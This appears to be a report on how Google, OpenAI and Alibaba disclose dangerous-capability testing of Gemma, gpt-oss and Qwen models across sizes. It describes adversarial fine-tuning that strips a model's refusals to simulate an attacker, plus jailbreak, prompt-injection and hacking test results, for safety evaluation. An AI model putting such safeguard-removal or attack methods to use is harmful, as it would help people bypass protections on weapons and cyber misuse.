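Google released Gemma 3 on March 12, 2025, in four sizes: 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma Team writes that it evaluated earlier Gemma models for extreme risks, but that it now follows a heuristic for its open models, under which a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". The team therefore chose a "streamlined set of evaluations" for Gemma 3 and reserved in-depth dangerous-capability assessments for models that might present a heightened risk.

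Google saw one reason for concern in Gemma 3, its improvement over Gemma 2 in science and mathematics, so it tested the models' CBRN knowledge. It described the same method as for Gemma 2, with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a knowledge test on chemical hazards. As with Gemma 2, it concluded that the knowledge of "Gemma 3 models" is low, without giving a score or naming a model size.

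Knowledge questions alone are weak evidence, though the team presents the assessment as an example of in-depth testing. Google published no score for either generation, so readers can't tell whether weapons knowledge grew along with the general scientific ability that prompted the test.

The team reports no cyber or autonomy result for Gemma 3, although the models had also improved at programming. Gemma 3 27B scores 29.7 on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, compared with 20.4 for Gemma 2 27B.

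Google described the same approach more cautiously on launch day. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) wrote that testing more capable models "often informs our assessment of less capable ones". Testing that informs an assessment may still not provide "sufficient assurance".

They were less cautious about the result than the team was in the technical report, which claims only that the models' knowledge is low. They describe the CBRN test as an evaluation of Gemma 3's potential for misuse in creating harmful substances, and report "a low risk level". Inferring low risk from low knowledge requires assuming that people who misuse the model would need it mainly for the kind of facts the questions covered.

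### Which "more capable model"?

Readers can check the heuristic only if Google names the more capable model and reports its test results. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does neither. That model could be a larger Gemma 3, an earlier Gemma or a Gemini model, and which one it is affects which sizes the heuristic could cover.

The team's own benchmark comparison helps narrow this down. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond is a selection of especially difficult science questions.

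| Benchmark | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 14.7 | 43.6 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 19.2 | 30.8 | 40.9 | 42.4 | 34.3 | 64.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.9 | 12.6 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 20.4 | 36.0 |
| MATH | 48.0 | 75.6 | 83.8 | 89.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 |

When comparing sizes within a family, the most natural meaning is a larger Gemma 3. Tests of the 27B would then cover the 12B, 4B and 1B. But Google reports no hacking or autonomy test of the 27B, so on this reading there are no results to cover the smaller models in those domains. The heuristic could help only with CBRN, where Google already attributes its result to the whole family.

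The team may instead have meant an earlier Gemma, since it mentions testing previous Gemma models just before introducing the heuristic. Google had tested Gemma 2 27B for both hacking and self-proliferation. That model is clearly more capable than Gemma 3 1B, but Gemma 3 12B and 27B beat it on all four benchmarks in the table. Gemma 3 4B scores lower than it on three of them and 20 points higher on MATH. In that case, applying the heuristic to the 12B and 27B would mean using tests of a less capable model to judge more capable ones, which reverses the heuristic.

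A Gemini model fits the wording best. Gemini 2.0 Pro outscores every size of Gemma 3 on every benchmark in the team's comparison, and Google built Gemma 3 from the same research as Gemini 2.0. This would also explain why Google reported no hacking test even for Gemma 3 27B. But readers would then need to know which Gemini model Google meant, how Google tested it and what the results were. They would also need to know whether Google judged the model safe because of its limited ability or because of safeguards that Google can maintain only on its own servers.

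Under any of these readings, Google states a general heuristic without identifying the test result it is relying on, so this isn't a stated extension like Meta's for Llama 3.2. The cyber and autonomy entries for Gemma 3 are therefore "no disclosed test", with the heuristic given in a note.

### The 270M

Google later added a much smaller model, the 270M, to the Gemma 3 family. It had 1.38 million downloads in one month, according to its download page. Its card is the same one used for the rest of Gemma 3, with two extra benchmark tables and updated details for the new size.

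Unlike the Gemma 2 card, this one has no section on dangerous capabilities and doesn't mention the CBRN test. Google reports that "across all model sizes" the model produced minimal policy violations, but the policies concern child safety, content such as harassment and hate speech, and representational harms such as bias.

According to the card, staff outside the development team run "assurance evaluations", keep the prompts secret from the developers and report the results to a Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. The technical report lists the CBRN test among these evaluations. Google may therefore have tested the 270M for more than it discloses.

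The CBRN result in the technical report predates the 270M, and Google applies it to the 270M in the card without explaining why it should carry over. Google could easily have pointed out that the 270M is weaker than the 1B on general benchmarks. The 270M scores 40.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, against 62.3 for the 1B, and 15.4 against 39.8 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

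### Gemma 4: a comparison with Gemini, but no results

Google announced Gemma 4 in four sizes on April 2, 2026, in posts including *Gemma 4* (Google, 2026) on its open-source blog. Google added a fifth size on June 3, which Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. It published the technical report in July.

The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out large lookup tables that take little computation to use. With those tables included, E2B has 5.1 billion parameters and E4B has 8 billion. The 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. The 12B and 31B are conventional models that use all of their parameters for each token.

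The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that "Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models." It adds that Google balances development speed with targeted testing while upholding its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced AI. But the report gives no CBRN, cyber or autonomy results for any of the five sizes, and it omits the Gemma 3 heuristic.

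The team writes in the report that "across all model sizes, the models produced minimal policy violations", but this result comes from a refusal test, not a dangerous-capability evaluation. Readers could mistake it for a disclosure of dangerous-capability results for each size. The policies in question are Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. "Dangerous content" includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so some of the prompts may have concerned weapons.

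The team also notes that it tested the models "without safety filters". These filters are separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Testing without them is more realistic for open weights, since users can run the model without them, but the model's trained refusals remain in place.

The cards and launch pages don't provide the missing information. Google DeepMind's card for the 31B repeats the comparison with Gemini and then lists only the content policies. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, instead states that the models undergo "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols as our proprietary models", and the safety section of Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemma 4*, has the same wording. Infrastructure security protects systems from intruders and doesn't test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

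Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is a separate document on testing one of Google's closed models under the framework. It covers, among other things, how far the model could reduce the cost of high-impact cyber attacks. The Gemma 4 report's reference list includes the framework but no such document for Gemma 4. Google built Gemma 4 from the same research as Gemini 3 but doesn't claim that the Gemini 3 Pro results cover any Gemma model.

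Google's reasoning for Gemma 3 suggests that a CBRN result for Gemma 4 would have been worth publishing. Google ran the earlier test because Gemma 3 had improved in science, with the 27B model scoring 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the previous generation. The score then nearly doubled, from 42.4 for Gemma 3 27B to 84.3 for Gemma 4 31B, which reasons step by step before answering. Google may well have run the test again, since it claims parity with Gemini, but it has not published a result.

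The entries for the last three generations are as follows.

| Model | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Unattributed result | Named result | Named result |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Unattributed result | Silent extension | Silent extension |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Unattributed result | No disclosed test | No disclosed test |
| Gemma 3 270M | Silent extension | No disclosed test | No disclosed test |
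| Gemma 4, all five sizes | No disclosed test | No disclosed test | No disclosed test |

### The claim that release has a "negligible effect"

For the first three generations of Gemma, Google also had an argument for release that didn't depend on testing each size. It wrote in *Gemma* that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given the capabilities of larger systems already accessible. It repeated the claim for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 but narrowed the comparison to open models, citing the number that were larger and more powerful.

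This argument is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. If a malicious user can already download a more capable model, a weaker one adds little. The argument is stronger when the comparison is only with other open models, because a company can monitor or cut off the users of a closed model. It also applies to every size in a family, and most easily to the smallest.

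However, Google relies here on other developers' models without examining their risks. It names no model and cites no dangerous-capability result to show that Gemma adds nothing. If every developer justified its releases by pointing to the others', overall risk could rise without anyone having measured it.

The argument also assumes that larger models are more capable, which was less clear for Gemma 3 than for earlier generations. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Gemma 3 27B scored 1338, ahead of much larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3 (1318) and Llama 3.1 405B (1269). Only one open model in the report's table, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher. People's preferences in conversation are a poor measure of dangerous capability, but Google offered no better comparison.

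How much Gemma 3 helps an attacker also depends on their hardware. Farabet and Warkentin promoted it as the most capable model that runs on a single chip, and showed that some competitors needed up to 32. A well-funded attacker could rent those chips and would gain little from Gemma. Someone with one chip could not run the larger models at full size, so Gemma 3 may have given them a more capable model than they could run before.

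The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* no longer contains the claim, and the team doesn't explain why. The claim would have been easier to defend in 2026 by the same leaderboard, because seven entries for larger open-weight models rank above Gemma 4 31B in the team's table from June of that year. The report keeps the Gemma 3 report's more general commitment to share models only when Google is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks.

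## What did OpenAI test on gpt-oss-120b, and what on gpt-oss-20b?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks before releasing it in August 2025. For biology and cyber, it also tested versions of the 120b that it had fine-tuned the way an attacker might, which neither Meta nor Google reported doing for Llama 3 or Gemma. OpenAI reports separate results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b mainly on tests of behaviour, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's written account of its biology and cyber results doesn't mention the 20b, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the 120b's results should apply to it.

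### Two questions about the 120b

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in the form it planned to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level in three categories: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the indicative thresholds for High in any of them.

OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in the biological and chemical category or in cyber, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It answered no to both. It published no equivalent questions about gpt-oss-20b.

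The question about advancing open models resembles Google's claim that releasing Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk, but OpenAI tested three models for comparison, whereas Google named none.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could train an existing model much further but could not build one like the 120b from scratch. They simulated this attacker by training separate versions of the model for biology and hacking, using OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for better answers. A novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology material, so the results probably overstate what a novice could achieve alone.

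A determined attacker might still do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their agent software was simple, and that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't add back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

gpt-oss-120b was trained on about half as much biology-related data as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, yet the two performed similarly on biology tests after anti-refusal training. This suggests that adding biology data might not quickly improve performance, and that reducing it did little to make gpt-oss-120b safer.

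### Five biology tests

The table lists the five biology tests in the card. The baseline for the long-form questions comes from Wallace and colleagues. An 80th-percentile baseline is a score that about a fifth of the experts exceeded, and a consensus baseline uses the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | Fine-tuned 120b |
|---|---|---|---|
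| Long-form biorisk questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems | 40% (average) | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure without hands-on experience | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |
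| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did well on written knowledge but worse at troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI cites this weakness when explaining its results, and adds that a text-only model has limited use in laboratory work that requires vision.

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists introduced realistic mistakes into 52 of their own laboratory procedures and described what went wrong as a result. Twelve other experts with PhDs then answered one question per procedure to set a baseline. An expert at the 80th percentile answered just over a third of the questions correctly, and no model reached that score. OpenAI's closed model o3 came closest.

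Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned 120b with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned 120b beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and scored lower than o3 on their other three internal biology tests. It also scored below the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA, which Wallace and colleagues describe as an 80th-percentile score and OpenAI, in the model card, calls a consensus score.

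SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the 120b. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned versions performed about as well as o3 on average across four sets of questions. SecureBio also ran a wider assessment that included biological design tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help, and found the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

The card's five "Biological and Chemical" tests give detailed evidence about gpt-oss-120b, but only on biology. OpenAI reports no separate test of chemical weapons knowledge and no test on radiological or nuclear weapons.

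### Would the release advance other people's options?

OpenAI first compared the 120b mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model. It added two more Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, when they came out partway through the work. OpenAI found that at least one of the three came close to the fine-tuned 120b on most of the biology tests.

SecureBio compared the fine-tuned 120b only with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found that the 120b generally did better. OpenAI based its final answer largely on the two newer models, so it might have found answering "no" harder to defend a few weeks earlier.

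Wallace and colleagues are less categorical than the card, writing that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the fine-tuned 120b scored significantly higher than the other open models. However, the researchers hadn't fine-tuned those models or given them the same browsing tools, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could already get from them.

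They also acknowledge that many releases could each add little risk but together become dangerous, which is the weakness in Google's argument for Gemma. OpenAI therefore had reason to also report an absolute assessment, which it did.

OpenAI made no separate comparison for gpt-oss-20b. As with Gemma 3, such a comparison would need to include the models that an attacker with modest hardware could already run.

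### Hacking: little gain from fine-tuning

OpenAI ran capture-the-flag (CTF) tests with more than 100 public challenges, sorted into high-school, university and professional levels. It no longer reports high-school results because those challenges have become too easy to be informative. It also gives no university-level score for the fine-tuned version, which had been trained on those challenges. On the professional set, that version scored three percentage points below o3.

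Fine-tuning raised the 120b's score on the professional hacking tasks only slightly, and Wallace and colleagues could not distinguish the increase from chance. In biology, much of the gain had come from removing refusals and improving web browsing, but the original 120b never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing seldom helped with them. When the model failed, it was often because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

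Wallace and colleagues also modelled the share of challenges solved after k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how repeated attempts tend to fail in similar ways. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is smaller, each extra attempt adds less. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

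The cyber range was harder and had five scenarios on emulated networks. OpenAI rated four of them light and one medium, and ran 30 trials of each test. No model solved any scenario unaided. OpenAI states in the card that none succeeded with hints either, whereas Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints". Both accounts support the conclusion that the 120b could not carry out these attacks on its own. The researchers had no human baseline, but they expected a security professional to solve every scenario.

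### Self-improvement: no adversarial fine-tuning

According to Wallace and colleagues, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it raises what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would.

OpenAI reports three tests in this category:

- SWE-bench Verified, in which the model fixes real software problems. OpenAI used 477 of them.
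- OpenAI PRs, in which the model reproduces code changes that OpenAI employees had made.
- PaperBench, in which the model reproduces published AI research from scratch. OpenAI used ten papers.

The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini on OpenAI PRs, and o3 and o4-mini remained the best models in the category.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b only for categories in which it thought the model could plausibly reach the High capability level. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was not close to that level in self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. Its main training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so they expected further training to uncover little hidden ability.

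Their hacking results lend this some support. Extra training brought little gain, which they attribute partly to the model's earlier training to act as an agent. But they didn't run the experiment for self-improvement, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for biology and cyber. The evidence also covers only part of autonomy, because OpenAI reports no test of whether the model can copy itself to other machines, which Google tested for Gemma 2 27B.

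### Does "the gpt-oss models" include the 20b?

OpenAI writes that "the gpt-oss models" do not show improved performance on self-improvement tasks. The plural could mean both sizes, a reading supported by OpenAI's note earlier in the card that its performance results describe the default performance of the 120b and the 20b "except where otherwise noted".

But the plural could also mean two versions of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues write that the card reports self-improvement results for "the released version of gpt-oss and the anti-refusal version", and their paper uses "gpt-oss" to mean gpt-oss-120b. They also list two benchmarks, SWE-Lancer and a set of research engineer interview questions, for which the card gives no results. OpenAI names only gpt-oss-120b in its general conclusion that the default model is below High in all three categories.

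The 20b does have its own score on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI also uses that test as a general benchmark. At the highest reasoning setting, the 20b scored 60.7% and the 120b 62.4%. At the medium setting, the 20b was slightly ahead, with 53.2% against 52.6%. Software engineering is only one part of AI research, but these scores are no reason to assume that the 20b is much weaker at AI research.

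### Where the 20b has its own results

OpenAI reports separate results for each size on tests of refusals, jailbreaks, instruction-following, hallucination and bias. The table shows some of these results. Refusal and jailbreak scores are the share of answers that OpenAI's grading models did not judge unsafe.

| Test | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals and jailbreaks (higher is better)** | | |
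| Violent wrongdoing, standard set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Violent wrongdoing, harder set | 0.817 | 0.744 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, harder set | 0.692 | 0.656 |
| Extremism, harder set | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 |
| **Keeping to higher-priority instructions (higher is better)** | | |
| Resisting prompt injection | 0.780 | 0.639 |
| Protecting a system prompt from extraction | 0.832 | 0.881 |
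| **Factual questions (SimpleQA)** | | |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.168 | 0.067 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.782 | 0.914 |

On the harder set of requests about violent wrongdoing, about 26% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were unsafe, compared with 18% of gpt-oss-120b's. The smaller model did better in a few categories, such as extremism. Because the results differed by size, OpenAI was right to measure both models.

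These figures are useful to a company that wants to put the 20b in a product, but they are little help in judging what an attacker could do with it.

The hallucination results are more relevant to capability. The 20b answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly as the 120b. OpenAI attributes the weakness of both models to their size, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. This could have supported an argument that the 20b is also less dangerous in biology, where knowledge matters, though giving it a browser could make up some of the difference. OpenAI notes that browsing tends to reduce hallucination, and it gave the fine-tuned 120b a browser for the biology tests.

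### No stated reason for leaving out the 20b

OpenAI comes closest to explaining the choice in the companion paper, where Wallace and colleagues write that they focus on "the more capable gpt-oss-120b", which they shorten to "gpt-oss" in the rest of the paper. They imply that the 20b is less capable, but don't state that the results apply to it.

OpenAI relied on its gpt-oss-120b results to cover gpt-oss-20b for CBRN and cyber, but did not state this in the card or the paper. By contrast, Meta wrote two sentences to cover its smallest Llama 3.2 models, and Google at least stated a general heuristic for Gemma 3.

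The shorthand "gpt-oss" makes the gap easy to miss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release "gpt-oss", which a reader who skipped the definition would naturally take to mean both models. Their title, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, doesn't include a model size either.

Testing only the 120b was arguably reasonable. If OpenAI's best fine-tuning methods couldn't bring the larger model to High, they probably wouldn't bring the smaller one there either. This assumes that the 20b is no more capable than the 120b after fine-tuning, and OpenAI published no fine-tuned result for the 20b that would show this. In the same card, OpenAI calls the 20b "surprisingly competitive" on general benchmarks for a model one-sixth the size of the 120b.

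Wallace and colleagues also mention that test scores don't measure how often a model hallucinates or how easy it is to fine-tune and run. The 20b looks less useful to an attacker because it hallucinates more, but more useful because it needs much less memory, which makes it easier to fine-tune and run. OpenAI doesn't weigh these differences against each other.

### What the outside reviewers examined

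OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. In response, it added training material on faulty laboratory procedures, built TroubleshootingBench and tried stronger agent software on the hacking tests.

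OpenAI describes the three urgent recommendations it rejected, none of which is about gpt-oss-20b. One was to run every evaluation with software that picks the best of several attempts. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it measures real laboratory risk imperfectly. The third was to compare the performance of open and closed models, counting refusals as failures. OpenAI doesn't describe the other eight recommendations it didn't adopt, so a reviewer may have asked about gpt-oss-20b in one of those.

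In its own published account, METR names only gpt-oss-120b. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI fully implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

OpenAI hasn't published those criteria. It told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR found ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't exceeded the expert baseline. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how far below High the fine-tuned 120b was. If the margin was wide, the lack of information about the 20b would matter less, because the assumption that the smaller model is weaker could be somewhat wrong without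 changing the conclusion.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The preliminary results METR saw came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments only after receiving the reviewers' advice. METR later checked the published paper against its urgent recommendations, but did not assess gpt-oss-120b's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

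METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method in response to criticism, but it isn't an independent finding that either model is safe.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and later releases

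OpenAI released two more open-weight models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each is a version of the gpt-oss model of the same size, fine-tuned to label content according to a policy that the user supplies.

This time OpenAI did explain why it relied on earlier tests. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the company trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI therefore determined that its earlier worst-case work "cross applies to these new models".

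This inference is weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b than for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which is a lightly changed version of the model OpenAI tested. The training data may show that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is no more dangerous than gpt-oss-20b, but the earlier worst-case testing covered only gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI made the easier argument, about training data, and again did not address the difference in size.

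The new report has no dangerous-capability results for either model, but it again gives refusal scores by size. On the harder set of requests about violent wrongdoing, the safeguard 20b scored 0.657 and the safeguard 120b scored 0.792, both lower than the original models. OpenAI doesn't recommend using either as a chatbot and ran these tests because people could use them that way anyway. In one table, two columns are labeled as the safeguard 120b, and only their order suggests that the last column is for the 20b.

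The entries for OpenAI's four open-weight models are as follows.

| Model | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Named result, with adversarial fine-tuning | Named result, with adversarial fine-tuning | Named result, without adversarial fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss-20b | Silent extension | Silent extension | Named score on SWE-bench Verified, otherwise unattributed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Stated extension | Stated extension | No disclosed test |
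| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Stated extension | Stated extension | No disclosed test |

The safeguard models have no autonomy entry because the worst-case work that OpenAI extended to them covered only biology and cyber.

On its research page, OpenAI lists nine releases between July 9 and November 4, 2026, and describes none as open-weight. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, shows how far OpenAI's other models have advanced since the comparison with o3. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be meaningfully below High in cyber, but warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical" for cyber, the level above High.

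## What do the Qwen reports disclose?

The technical reports for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 cover 20 open-weight model sizes. Alibaba's Qwen Team discloses no CBRN, cyber or autonomy result for any of them, so all 20 are listed as "no disclosed test" in all three domains. The only safety test the team has published for a released model is a refusal test of the largest Qwen2 model. Meta and OpenAI have each published a dangerous-capability result for a Qwen model.

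| Generation | Open-weight sizes | Safety results in the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B, 72B | Harmful-response rates for the 72B |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | None for a released size |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | None |

In names such as 57B-A14B, the second number is the count of active parameters in billions.

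### Qwen2: a refusal test of the 72B

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety test in several languages that compared Qwen2-72B with GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The test used likely jailbreak prompts on four topics and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Harmful answers (%) | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
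|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2-72B did as well as GPT-4 or slightly better on every topic, though Yang and colleagues write that there is still much room for improvement, especially on pornography.

A model passes this test by declining to answer. Yang and colleagues say they were checking whether models can give "safe responses by rejection". The score of zero for illegal behaviour may therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, as gpt-oss-120b's zero on OpenAI's biology questions did.

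The topics also don't match the three domains well. "Illegal behaviour" might include some requests about weapons or hacking, but Yang and colleagues don't give examples, the number of prompts or the languages they used.

The refusal test covers only one of the five sizes. The team designed the 0.5B and 1.5B models for devices such as phones, earphones and smart glasses, but doesn't report how often they refuse. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss show that refusal rates can differ between sizes. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues did give results for two sizes, the 72B and the 7B, when they checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data.

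The test also leaves out the base models, which Yang and colleagues released alongside the instruction-tuned versions and describe as "unaligned to human preferences". Someone who wants a Qwen2 model without trained refusals may therefore not need to remove them, since they can start from the base version and train it for their own purpose.

### Qwen2.5: safety scores for a reward model

The Qwen Team dropped the refusal test from its next report, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The figures labelled "Safety" and "Harmlessness" in that report describe a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training.

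The team trained the reward model to prefer answers that were truthful, helpful, concise, relevant, harmless and unbiased. It then tested how well the model's preferences matched reference judgements. On the safety part of the Reward Bench benchmark, the reward model scored 92.71, close to three rivals that scored between 91.50 and 95.10. A high score means the reward model can usually recognise the safer of two answers, but it doesn't measure how often Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen2.5-0.5B gives unsafe answers.

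The Qwen team warns against that inference because it found that higher scores on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily lead to a better model after training. The figures are therefore only weak evidence about refusals and no evidence about dangerous capabilities.

The missing tests matter more because Qwen2.5 was so capable. The Qwen team presents the 72B as a rival to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had used in its studies of attack planning and hacking. The 72B scored higher on MATH (83.1 against 73.8) and on the programming test LiveCodeBench (55.5 against 41.6), and slightly lower on the science test GPQA (49.0 against 51.1). It was also much easier to run because it had less than a fifth of the parameters.

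Alibaba could have cited Meta's results to argue that a model of similar ability was unlikely to be more dangerous. That argument would have had gaps, since the 72B scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and Meta's studies were too small to rule out a modest uplift. But readers could at least have examined the reasoning.

### Qwen3: "alignment" tests that don't measure safety

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sorts the tests of the finished models into five groups: general tasks, alignment, mathematics and reasoning, agents and coding, and multilingual tasks. The alignment tests cover how precisely a model follows instructions, how much people like its answers and how well it writes. They don't cover safety, which the name might suggest because AI researchers often use "alignment" for the problem of making models behave as people intend.

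The agent tests come closest to an autonomy evaluation. The main one, BFCL, measures whether a model calls software tools correctly. The Qwen3 Technical Report also describes training the models through many-step interactions with real software environments to make them better at "long-horizon decision-making tasks". It doesn't report whether this ability extends to tasks such as self-replication.

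The account of the training data mentions safety once. The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject, safety and other qualities, and used the labels to choose the training mixture. It doesn't explain what it counted as unsafe or whether it removed any such text. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biology texts out of the data for gpt-oss.

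Google ran a CBRN test on Gemma 3 because the model had improved in science, and by the same reasoning Qwen3 should have had one too. Gemma 3's largest size had gained about 8 points on GPQA Diamond, and Qwen3 gained far more. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.0 on that benchmark, while Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 62.9 when answering directly and 71.1 when reasoning step by step first. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 70.7 with reasoning, up from 30.7 for Qwen2.5-72B.

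Qwen3's download pages don't supply the missing risk information either, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which rates Alibaba's disclosures about the model on a long list of yes-or-no indicators. The raters checked the technical report, Hugging Face and GitHub. They gave Alibaba credit for naming the abilities it had trained for and publishing test results for them. They gave it no credit for disclosing the risks it had considered, measurements of those risks, outside evaluators, safeguards or risk thresholds, and found only "scattered references to general safety considerations".

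Those ratings cover what Alibaba published about one generation of models, so they don't rule out a company-wide safety commitment published elsewhere. Such a commitment could show what Alibaba promised to test, but not the test results for any particular model size.

Alibaba also offers Qwen3Guard, a separate set of models that screen text for unsafe content. They may make a company's product safer, but their accuracy doesn't show what information Qwen3 can provide about weapons or hacking, and an attacker can run Qwen3 without them.

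### Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8

The Qwen models of 2026 are far larger. On February 17, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen3.5* on the first two models of the Qwen3.5 generation, one proprietary and one with open weights. The open model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. Alibaba offered it on Hugging Face, GitHub and its own site, ModelScope. Winkler reports in *Qwen3.5 family* that the generation came in various sizes.

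Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest Qwen3. It uses roughly 95 billion of them for each token, according to *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, which is software for running language models. Qwen distributes the weights through Hugging Face.

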